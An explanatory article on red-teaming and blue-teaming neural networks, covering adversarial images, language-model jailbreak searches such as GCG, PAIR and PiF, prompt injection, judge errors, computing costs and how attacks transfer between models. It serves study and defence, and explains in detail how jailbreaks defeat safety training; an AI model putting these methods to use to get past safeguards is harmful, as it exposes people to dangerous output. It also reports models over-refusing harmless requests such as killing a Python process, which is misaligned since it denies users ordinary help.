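# Red teams and blue teams for neural networks: how weaknesses are found and repaired, and what the computation costs

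## What do a red team and a blue team do to a neural network?

In neural network safety, a red team consists of people or programs that search for inputs that make a network behave wrongly or harmfully. A blue team consists of people or programs that repair those weaknesses by retraining the network or guarding its inputs and outputs. Both terms come from the military by way of computer security. Both jobs involve running the network, often a great many times, so they can require a lot of computation.

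### Networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes for pieces of text. The output may be a score for each possible label, or for each possible next word. The network computes the output through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. To train the network, a developer feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones using a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

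Training therefore needs two kinds of computation. A forward pass runs an input through the layers to produce an output. A backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The backward pass can also compute gradients for the input, which an attacker uses to change the input so that the loss goes up, without changing the weights.

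An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, a computer stores a colour photograph of a dog, 32 pixels by 32, as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the network scores "dog" half a point above "cat", and that each number affects this lead by only 0.01 points per unit of brightness. The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 0.03, which a person would hardly notice. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Changing one number barely reduces the lead, but changing all of them at once, each in the direction given by its gradient, removes 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96 points, and the label flips to "cat". Real networks do not respond linearly, so attackers usually take several small steps and recompute the gradients at each.

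An attacker cannot change a word slightly in this way, and has to swap or add whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, gives an example with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model that Meta trained to refuse dangerous requests. Lin gave the model a request for bomb-making instructions, deleted one token at a time, and measured how much each deletion changed the model's classification of the request's intent. The word "bomb" accounted for 37% of the total effect. After an automated search appended a string of 19 near-meaningless tokens, "bomb" accounted for 7% and the string for 63%, and the safeguard failed. Lin thinks the string works by drawing the model's focus away from the dangerous words. The deletion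 scores are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

Such an input is a jailbreak, which gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a different attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) write in *Attack Atlas* that both attacks are easy because language models cannot tell the developer's part of an input from the rest, and because the attacker needs little more than a keyboard.

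### From war games to machine learning

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of the security literature, derives the term from the symbols on NATO and American military maps. Either way, the colours are older than the name "red team", which the United States military was using by the 1960s for the people who played the Soviet Union, against a blue team that played the United States.

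Computer security adopted both the term and the practice. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems, and companies hired "tiger teams" in the 1990s for much the same work. In June 1997, the agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced exercise with mock cyber attacks on the Department of Defense. In such exercises, the blue team defends its own machines during the attack. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red team". Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

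Methods for repairing software don't transfer easily to neural networks. A typical software fault is an isolated mistake, such as a program that fails to check what a user types, and a programmer can often remove it with a small change to the code. In a network, the weights that mislabel the altered picture of a dog also label thousands of other pictures correctly, so adjusting them to fix one input changes the outputs for others. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness.

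Sinha and colleagues rightly say that the contrast is not absolute. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between the networks of the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both problems by blocking known exploits, layering safeguards and increasing the resources an attack requires. A blue team for a neural network is mostly in the same position. If it cannot remove a weakness, it can still make the weakness harder to exploit, so a defence is judged partly by the resources an attacker needs to get past it.

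### The cycle and its computing bill

Lin's thesis combines the two roles in a "red–blue adversarial framework". The blue team uses the weaknesses that the red team finds to guide its repairs. The more robust networks then prompt the red team to build stronger attacks, which uncover deeper weaknesses. Lin's central claim is that existing methods on both sides require so much computation that they are hard to apply to large models.

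An attack that a red team has optimised against one model often fails against another, so the team has to generate a new one for each model. Lin considers this time-consuming, and unsuitable for proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private. Attacks that need the target's gradients cannot run directly on such a model, but others can search for a jailbreak using only queries. The blue team's standard remedy is adversarial training, which generates attacks against the network while it trains. Each attack takes several forward and backward passes to make.

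Lin measured computation on modest equipment, a single graphics processor, using small image classifiers or models of around seven billion weights. The measurements are good evidence that one method needs less computation than another, but they don't show whether the more demanding method is out of reach for a company that trains frontier models. There is an obvious reason to doubt that it is, since OpenAI reports using as much compute on GPT-Red, a model built to attack its other models, as on a large post-training run.

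### Once round the loop

A round begins with a threat model, the stated limits on an attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide it into the criteria that make an output a failure, the goals the attacker might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, including its resources. The attacker's access to the network affects cost more than most other conditions. White-box attackers can read the network's weights and gradients, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. The criteria for failure depend on where the network will be used. Rawat and colleagues observe that a question about building a bomb is malicious when a member of the public asks a general chatbot, but may be routine in an application for a defence organisation.

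The red team then searches for attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), describes automated attacks on language models as searches through possible prompts, each with a goal and an operation that turns one candidate prompt into the next. People also search by trial and error. The survey describes the two approaches as complementary, because automated searches scale well but tend to keep producing similar attacks.

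Someone or something must next judge whether each output is a failure. For a mislabelled photograph this is trivial. For text it is a serious source of error. A program that looks for phrases of refusal will pass an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions, and a second language model in the role of judge brings its own biases. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what such errors do to the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals for which an attack works. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

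measured rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Suppose two models both fail on half of all attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

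How a blue team can repair a network depends on what it controls. A developer can retrain the network, but most organisations that use language models reach them only through a provider's interface. For these organisations, Rawat and colleagues list filters on inputs and outputs, written instructions to the model, and restrictions on access. Either kind of repair can make a model refuse harmless requests. Lin, Mu and colleagues cite models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a routine request from a programmer whose software has frozen.

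The round ends when the red team attacks the repaired system. Replaying the old attacks is a weak test because the blue team built the repair around them, so a serious test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Rawat and colleagues note that developers keep retraining models, rewriting their instructions and connecting them to new documents, so testing has to continue and the people running it have to choose between coverage and spending.

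### Four units of cost

Researchers use four main units to report how much work this takes: the number of forward and backward passes, the number of queries (inputs sent to a model under attack), processor time (usually in hours on a named chip), and hours of human work.

Queries, passes and processor time can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A pass through a network of 70 billion weights takes about ten times the arithmetic of a pass through a similar network of seven billion, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one. A query to an image classifier is one forward pass, but a language model needs about one pass for every token it writes, so a single query with a long answer may take hundreds. Processor time varies with the chip and with how well the software uses it. A black-box attacker cannot run a backward pass through the target and has to rely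 on queries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that got this wrong. Huang and colleagues had credited their own jailbreak with an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix. Their method used no backward passes, but it drew 392 answers to each request under various settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps, each with a backward pass, and then got a single answer. Repetition alone can greatly raise the success rate. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues asked each of 160 unaltered questions 50 times at a setting that makes the answers more random, and got at least one success on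 83% of the questions.

Human hours are the least well documented. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the exercises used expert testers and lasted six or seven months before release. None of the six came with a full account of its monetary cost.

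### A loose term

Feffer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that "red teaming" covers too many activities to provide any assurance. The six exercises they examined ranged from narrow studies of national-security risks to open-ended hunts for "harmful" behaviour. The 104 research papers they surveyed used the term for manual probing, automated search and the poisoning of training data. Problematic behaviour turned up in all six exercises, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the practice has become too narrow, because it tests finished models for flaws and neglects the people and software around them, as well as the decision to build the system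 at all.

Feffer and colleagues propose a remedy for much of the first objection. They list questions for testers to answer, including what the threat model is, how much time and compute the participants have, and what would count as success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why the answers matter. A measured rate of harm depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur argues that recording these details makes it possible to calculate which claims a result supports.

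Disclosure does not fix a badly chosen test. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A stated budget also does not ensure that testers spread their effort. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers who kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce because they were short of time.

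An ordinary red team also cannot know how many flaws it has missed. In one variant of the exercise, the red team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and a blue team that does not know what the flaw is has to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can score the blue team as well as the model, but only on the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

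## How does a red team search for a failure, and what does one search cost?

A red team has to generate candidate inputs and work out which ones are getting closer to a failure, unless someone has planted a flaw for it to find. An attacker with white-box access can tell from the gradients, while other attackers have to infer it from the model's outputs. The amount of computation a search needs depends on how many candidates it tries and how much computation each one takes.

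### Images: one step or many

The cheapest attack on an image classifier takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each number in the image, and the sign function keeps only whether that entry is positive or negative. Every number therefore moves by the full perturbation budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. To make the network output a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

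FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the attacker wants to check the result. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this crude method to work because they thought networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up, as in the dog example. In one of their tests, a maxout network (a type of classifier) mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of an algorithm that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation.

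Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats the FGSM update in smaller steps:

xₛ = P(xₛ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₛ₋₁, y))).

The step size is α, and P is the projection. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, P returns it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. A brightness value that starts at 0.500 and rises at every step reaches 0.531 after four steps, and the projection stops it from rising further. Later steps can still lower it or change other parts of the image.

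An attack with K steps requires K forward and K backward passes. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps. They also ran the attack from many random starting points near each image and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They argued from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do better.

Restarts multiply the computation. Lin tests classifiers with 50 steps and ten restarts, or 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total equals 1,500 forward passes, compared with three for FGSM. A test set of 10,000 images needs five million passes in each direction. Small classifiers run fast enough for this to be practical as a final test.

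An attacker without gradients could estimate them by changing one input number at a time and recording how the scores change. For a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers, this takes 3,072 extra forward passes to get roughly the information that one backward pass provides. Practical black-box attacks are more efficient. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) mention two, HopSkipJump and SimBA, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. Both query the classifier with altered images. HopSkipJump uses the answers to estimate where the label changes, and SimBA is designed to use few queries.

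### Why the same steps fail on text

PGD also works on images given to a language model. Lin used it on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 32/255. The attack altered the image until the model became likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a phrase of agreement.

Text can't be changed in such small steps. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and converts each one into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who has the model's weights can take a gradient step on an embedding, but the result will almost certainly lie between the embeddings of real tokens and match nothing a person could type. Rounding it to the nearest real token may undo the improvement.

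A red team cannot try every suffix, because a 20-token suffix drawn from a 32,000-token vocabulary has 32,000²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁰. Even changing only one token of an existing suffix leaves 640,000 choices (20 × 32,000).

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested whether two methods, PEZ and GBDA, could make a model write an exact harmful sentence. Both methods search over continuous stand-ins for tokens. Both failed on every sentence with Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two openly available models. The paper's own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2.

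### Greedy coordinate gradient

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix to put after it. The search needs a number to minimise, and Zou and colleagues chose

L = −log p(target | request and suffix),

where the target is an affirmative opening that restates the request. If the model begins by agreeing, it tends to continue with the forbidden answer. Aiming for a complete answer would tie the search to one wording out of many. Aiming only for an agreeable first word has a different drawback, since the search might find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and cheerfully do something else.

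The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and repeats four operations:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to find how the loss responds to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate for all 640,000 possible swaps.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 of those swaps at random and compute the true loss of each with a forward pass.
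4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The gradient only produces a shortlist. Its estimates assume that the loss is linear, and replacing one word with another is a large enough change to make them unreliable, so the algorithm checks a sample of the shortlist directly.

With the default of 500 steps, evaluating the candidates takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 forward passes. The gradients add 500 forward and 500 backward passes, which take about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes, or less than 1% of the total. Zou and colleagues call the forward evaluations "by far the dominant computation".

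The success rate depends heavily on how the algorithm uses those passes. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG draws its candidates from all 20 positions. With 512 candidates per step for both methods, AutoPrompt got Llama 2 to produce 3% of the exact sentences, and GCG got it to produce 57%. When any reasonable attempt at the harmful task counted as success, the rates were closer, at 45% for AutoPrompt and 56% for GCG.

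### One language model against another

GCG needs the target's weights, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model (the attacker) writes prompts for another (the target). A judge, also a language model, decides whether each of the target's answers counts as a jailbreak. If an answer doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes a new version. The attacker's input includes the whole history, while the target receives only the current prompt.

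By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations side by side for at most three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries. Chao and colleagues chose many short conversations after testing longer ones. Most successes came in the first or second round, and results got worse beyond 50 rounds because the attacker kept repeating itself. Trying a new idea was usually a better use of a query than refining an old one. They also gave the attacker three kinds of instruction, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. The role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B.

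A smaller attacker can do better than a larger one. Mixtral, an open model, jailbroke Vicuna on 88 of 100 test requests, with an average of 10 queries per success. The larger GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69, with an average of 28.6 queries per success. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a weaker attacker, and that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

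The average of 10 queries on Vicuna covers only the searches that succeeded. If each of the 12 failed searches used its full 90 queries, the whole test took 1,960 queries, or about 22 per jailbreak. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests, with an average of 56 queries per success. Counting the 96 failed searches the same way raises the average to about 2,200 queries per jailbreak. PAIR found no jailbreaks on Claude 2, so the number of queries needed per jailbreak there is unknown.

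The same correction applies to GCG, where the result depends heavily on how success is defined. At the 56% success rate that Zou and colleagues measured on Llama 2, one jailbreak takes about 457,000 candidate passes. Chao and colleagues ran GCG on the same model and measured a 2% success rate, which implies 12.8 million passes per jailbreak. The two teams used different requests and judges.

The judge also affects how long a search runs, because a missed success prolongs it and a false alarm ends it too soon. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 examples. GPT-4 matched the experts most often, but it mislabeled 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open model that mislabeled only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. With this judge, the reported successes are more trustworthy, but the reported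 number of queries is probably higher than PAIR needs.

Some jailbreaks require no search. As a baseline, Chao and colleagues put each test request into ten popular templates that people had written and shared online. On Vicuna, the templates worked 56% of the time on average, the same rate that GCG reached after 256,000 candidate passes per request. Chao and colleagues had picked the ten most successful templates, so the average overstates how well a typical template works, and the same templates never worked on Llama 2. Even so, a sensible red team would try the known templates first and save the searches that take more computation for requests where the templates fail.

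### What Lin measured

Lin timed both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with each weight stored in 8 bits to save memory. The thesis also includes Lin's own attack, Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), which replaces words in the request itself. The first two columns below are Lin's averages per request, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Attack and the model used to build it | Queries | Seconds | Seconds per query | Hours for 520 requests |
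|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 495.4 | 494.3 | 1.0 | 71.4 |
| PAIR, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 138.1 | 16.4 | 19.9 |
| PiF, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.5 | 32.7 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| PiF, BERT-Large | 21.9 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

PAIR needed 59 times fewer queries than GCG but was only 3.6 times faster. In each PAIR round, the attacker writes a critique and a new prompt, and then the target writes an answer. Each token of this text takes a separate pass through a model, and the passes must run one after another. GCG can test a candidate in a single pass because the target phrase is already given and only its probability has to be computed. It can also process many candidates together.

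The GCG figure almost certainly counts steps of the algorithm, because Lin capped the search at 500 steps and the average is just below that. If each step tested the default 512 candidates, the search ran about 254,000 forward passes per request. Chao and colleagues count candidates, which is why they put GCG at 256,000 queries. Comparing the two sources directly would make one version of GCG seem 500 times more efficient than the other.

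PiF's queries also appear to be steps. In each step, the published algorithm removes each token of the request in turn to measure how much it matters, then tests 15 replacements for one token. For a 12-token request, that is nearly 30 forward passes per step.

The running times also differ. Chao and colleagues report that GCG took 1.8 hours per request on an A100, a data-centre processor, or about 13 seconds per step. Lin's steps took one second. Chao and colleagues attacked a model with 13 billion weights, compared with seven billion for Lin's, which explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of seven must come from Lin using a faster set-up or fewer candidates per step.

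Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needs 34 seconds, 2.6 cents and 366 megabytes of memory for each successful attack on Vicuna. PAIR sent its requests to models run by commercial providers, so the memory figure covers only the machine that sent them. The 2.6 cents paid for computation on the providers' processors.

The two sources also differ on PAIR's query count for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lin reports 8.4, and Chao and colleagues report 56. A looser test of success in Lin's thesis would explain much of the gap. Lin removed PAIR's separate judge, and the thesis's basic measure counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When Lin sent PAIR's prompts to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, 56% of the replies passed that test, but they averaged only 1.5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

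### From one request to a full test

AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Lin used, contains 520 entries. Running GCG separately on each request takes 520 × 494.3 seconds, or about 71 hours, on Lin's set-up. Chao and colleagues measured 1.8 hours per request, and at that rate the same test would take 936 hours, or 39 days. Both figures are for one model, so repeating the search for each of ten versions would take about 714 hours even at Lin's speed.

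The searches are independent, so eight processors could finish the 71 hours of work in about nine hours. A student with only one processor would notice the wait. If a processor rents for two dollars an hour (an assumed price), one full test costs about $143 at Lin's speed and $1,870 at the slower one. Those sums are trivial for a company that trains large models, although they grow with the size of the model and the length of the prompt.

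A model with 70 billion weights needs ten times the arithmetic per pass, so Lin's 71 hours would become about 714 on the same hardware. Memory is also a problem. GCG used 72 gigabytes on Vicuna-13B in Chao and colleagues' test. At the usual two bytes each, 70 billion weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes. An A100 holds at most 80, so the attacker has to spread the model over several processors or store the weights at lower precision.

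Computation grows at least in proportion to prompt length. Suppose a GCG candidate is about 70 tokens long, including the target phrase. Placing a 2,000-token document in front of it makes a full pass take about 30 times as much computation. The part of the work that relates each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length. The attacker can avoid much of this work when the added text comes before the suffix. These models process text from left to right, so the intermediate results for the earlier text are the same for every candidate and can be computed once and stored. Text after the suffix has to be processed again for each candidate. In PAIR, the attacker model processes a growing conversation at each round, which is another reason to keep conversations short.

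### Getting more from each search

The 71-hour estimate assumes a separate search for each request, but one search can cover many. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests, adding new requests only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests that the search had not used, the suffix worked for 98% on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama 2 result is better than the 56% that separate searches achieved, possibly because a suffix that has to work on many requests can't be tailored to any one of them.

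Such a search takes at most 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million candidate passes, compared with 133 million for 520 separate searches. This reduces the computation by a factor of at least 20, but the developer learns less about individual requests. An attacker may also be able to reuse a suffix on other models.

PiF (Lin et al., 2025) uses a smaller search. At each step, the algorithm picks a word that has little influence on how the model interprets the request's intent. It selects the one of 15 likely replacements that most changes this interpretation, and keeps the swap if the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one. It needs no gradients and generates no long passages. Built on Llama 2, PiF took 32.7 seconds per request, about a fifteenth of GCG's time and a quarter of PAIR's. Built on BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model, it took 4.6 seconds, so 520 requests would take 40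 minutes.

PiF is faster, but the replies it gets are of lower quality. Using BERT-Large against Llama-2-13B-Chat, it avoided a refusal on 84% of requests, but the replies averaged only 2.15 on the five-point harmfulness scale, where Lin defines a 2 as a restrained reply with warnings or general information. Replacing words can also change what the request asks for, so some of these replies may answer a milder question. PiF is clearly a faster way to get past a refusal, but it saves less time per dangerous answer than the times alone suggest.

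Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to get more distinct failures from a fixed number of queries. Their program starts from a set of known problem prompts. A language model expands and mutates these prompts, changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or the surrounding situation, and a detector scores the target's answers in six categories, including data theft and deliberate underperformance. The program looks for a set of prompts p₁, p₂, … that maximises

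Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ)),

where M(pᵢ) is the target's answer to prompt i, Vⱼ is the detector's score for category j, and wⱼ is the weight given to that category. Three constraints apply. The set can't exceed a fixed size, its prompts must differ from one another by a minimum amount, and it must produce a clear failure in a minimum share of the categories. If the prompts cause clear failures in five of the six categories, for example, coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Without the last two constraints, the program could score well by finding one jailbreak and rewording it endlessly.

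On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities. With the same query budget, human experts found 12, fixed templates 18, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack, 23. The program therefore found 3.9 times as many as the experts and twice as many as AdvPrompter. The query budget leaves out the computation needed to run the language model that writes the program's prompts. It also leaves out the experts' time, which accounts for most of their cost. The comparison covers a single target, and Wei and colleagues put their detector's accuracy at 89%.

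### From weeks to hours

These measurements all leave out much of a red team's work: choosing the attacks, connecting them to the target, writing code to score the answers, and starting again when the first plan fails. Dheekonda and colleagues of the security company Dreadnode write that operators spend weeks on this. Their solution is an agent, a language model that can plan a task and operate software. An operator describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects the attacks, runs them and writes the report. It can choose from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods.

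Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts the time needed from "weeks to hours". In their case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, one of Meta's open models, without any human-written code and succeeded on about 85% of attempts. The main attack was Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method based on PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones.

The claim comes from a company describing its own product, and it concerns human labour. An agent that launches PAIR still has to wait for the attacker, target and judge models to run. The agent also makes large searches easier to start. Pairing each of 45 attacks with each of 450 transformations gives 20,250 combinations. At PAIR's limit of 90 queries each, trying them all on one request would take about 1.8 million queries. No sensible operator would do that, but an operator who no longer has to build each test by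 hand can run many more tests, which increases the computing bill.

People can also reduce the computation. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests by hand. Simple changes, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, brought the success rate close to 100%.

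## Can one attack be reused against many models?

A red team that searches for new attacks on every model repeats the full computation each time. It could avoid most of that computation if its attacks transferred, meaning that prompts or images made on one model (the source) also worked on others (the targets). If every attack transferred to every target, testing ten models with GCG would take one 71-hour round of searches on Lin's set-up instead of ten, plus 520 replies from each of the other nine models. The team could also test models whose developers keep the weights private, because sending a finished prompt requires no gradients.

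Lin built attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG and PAIR, and others on BERT-Large with PiF, then sent them all to six target models. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a reply without a stock refusal phrase, followed by the average harmfulness of the replies on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | PiF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% (1.05) | 56.2% (1.52) | 83.8% (2.15) |
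| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7% (1.05) | 67.3% (2.42) | 98.5% (2.46) |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% (3.23) | 79.6% (1.89) | 99.2% (4.22) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 96.1% (3.24) | 81.8% (2.29) | 99.2% (3.40) |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% (1.80) | 85.6% (2.16) | 97.7% (2.53) |
| o1-preview | 43.3% (1.53) | 72.1% (1.77) | 93.1% (2.50) |

GCG's suffixes got past Llama-2-13B-Chat, the source's larger sibling, on only seven of the 520 requests. They got past Vicuna-13B on 480.

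### Why suffixes fail on a new model

Lin's explanation is that the suffixes overfit the source model. Each token's effect depends on the tokens before it and on the model's weights. A long search keeps any combination that lowers the loss on the source model, whether or not it would work on other models.

The deletion test gives some support for this. The 19-token GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model but only 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, while the share of the word "bomb" rose from 7% to 12%. The share of the text that PAIR added around the same request fell from 67% to 43%. When Lin swapped the two halves of the GCG suffix, its share on the source model fell to 40%. These scores all come from one request.

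Lin then totaled the changes in scores between source and target across AdvBench, and got about 12,900 for GCG, 9,300 for PAIR and 1,900 for PiF. These totals include the change for every token, so longer prompts tend to have higher totals. In Lin's example, PAIR adds 130 tokens to the request, while PiF adds none. If a typical request has 12 tokens and PAIR usually adds 130, the change per token is about 65 for PAIR and 156 for PiF, which reverses their order. GCG still has the largest change, at roughly 400 per token.

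Overfitting also can't explain why the suffixes worked so well on Vicuna and Mistral. A suffix that relied on peculiarities of Llama-2-7B-Chat should fail on most other models, yet these succeeded more often on Vicuna than GCG did in other teams' direct attacks on Llama 2. Vicuna is probably easier to jailbreak. The hand-written templates, which weren't fitted to any model's weights, showed the same pattern.

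The 1.4% is hard to interpret because the table has no row for the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. If GCG worked on 56% of requests to that model, as it did for Zou and colleagues, nearly all of its successful suffixes failed to transfer. If it worked on only 2%, as it did for Chao and colleagues, most of its successful suffixes may have transferred, and the rate was low because the search found so few. Lin's searches ran almost to their step limit on average, so if they stopped at the first success, few succeeded.

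How well an attack transfers also varies with the requests used to test it. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, GCG's success rate against GPT-4 was 87%, three times its rate on AdvBench.

### Cheap prompts and many tries

Lin designed PiF to leave less room for overfitting. It does not aim for a fixed opening phrase, and it spreads its changes over several words so that no single part of the prompt dominates how the model interprets the intent. In Lin's demonstration, it changes "to" into "the" in "how to build a bomb". Lin calls such replacements synonyms, but "the" is not a synonym for "to", because the source model only predicts which words could fill the gap.

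The search takes as little as 4.6 seconds per request, but it doesn't produce a single prompt that works on every model. The published algorithm sends the current version of the request to the target after every step, up to 50 times. With BERT-Large, requests took an average of 21.9 tries. These repeated tries give PiF an advantage in the table if each GCG suffix got only one.

A team could still reuse PiF's output against any number of models, because the target's replies affect only when the search stops. The team could write all 50 versions of each request in advance. BERT-Large takes about 0.21 seconds per step, so the full list of 26,000 prompts would take about an hour and a half to write.

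Writing the replies would then account for most of the computation, and reusing the prompts saves none of that work. At 21.9 tries per request, each target writes about 11,400 replies, or 3.4 million tokens if a reply averages 300 tokens. Lin's 4.6 seconds can hardly include this work, because that would leave about a fifth of a second per reply, and a model with 13 billion weights can't write a full answer that quickly.

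### What counts as success on GPT-4

PiF succeeded on 97.7% of requests to GPT-4 when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful, the rate fell to 63.6%, or about 177 fewer successes.

Even the lower figure favors the attack, because Lin used the judge during the search. Whenever GPT-4 judged a reply harmless, the algorithm replaced more words and tried again, giving GPT-4 another chance to wrongly flag a harmless reply. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would have a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50, if its errors were independent. PiF's successive prompts resemble one another, so the errors would not be independent, and GPT-4 may have a lower error rate. But repeated tries can still turn a small error rate into a high measured success rate.

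The judge's instructions, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, were also loose. The judge was told to check whether the text contained anything potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal or harmful, but not whether the reply would help someone carry out the request.

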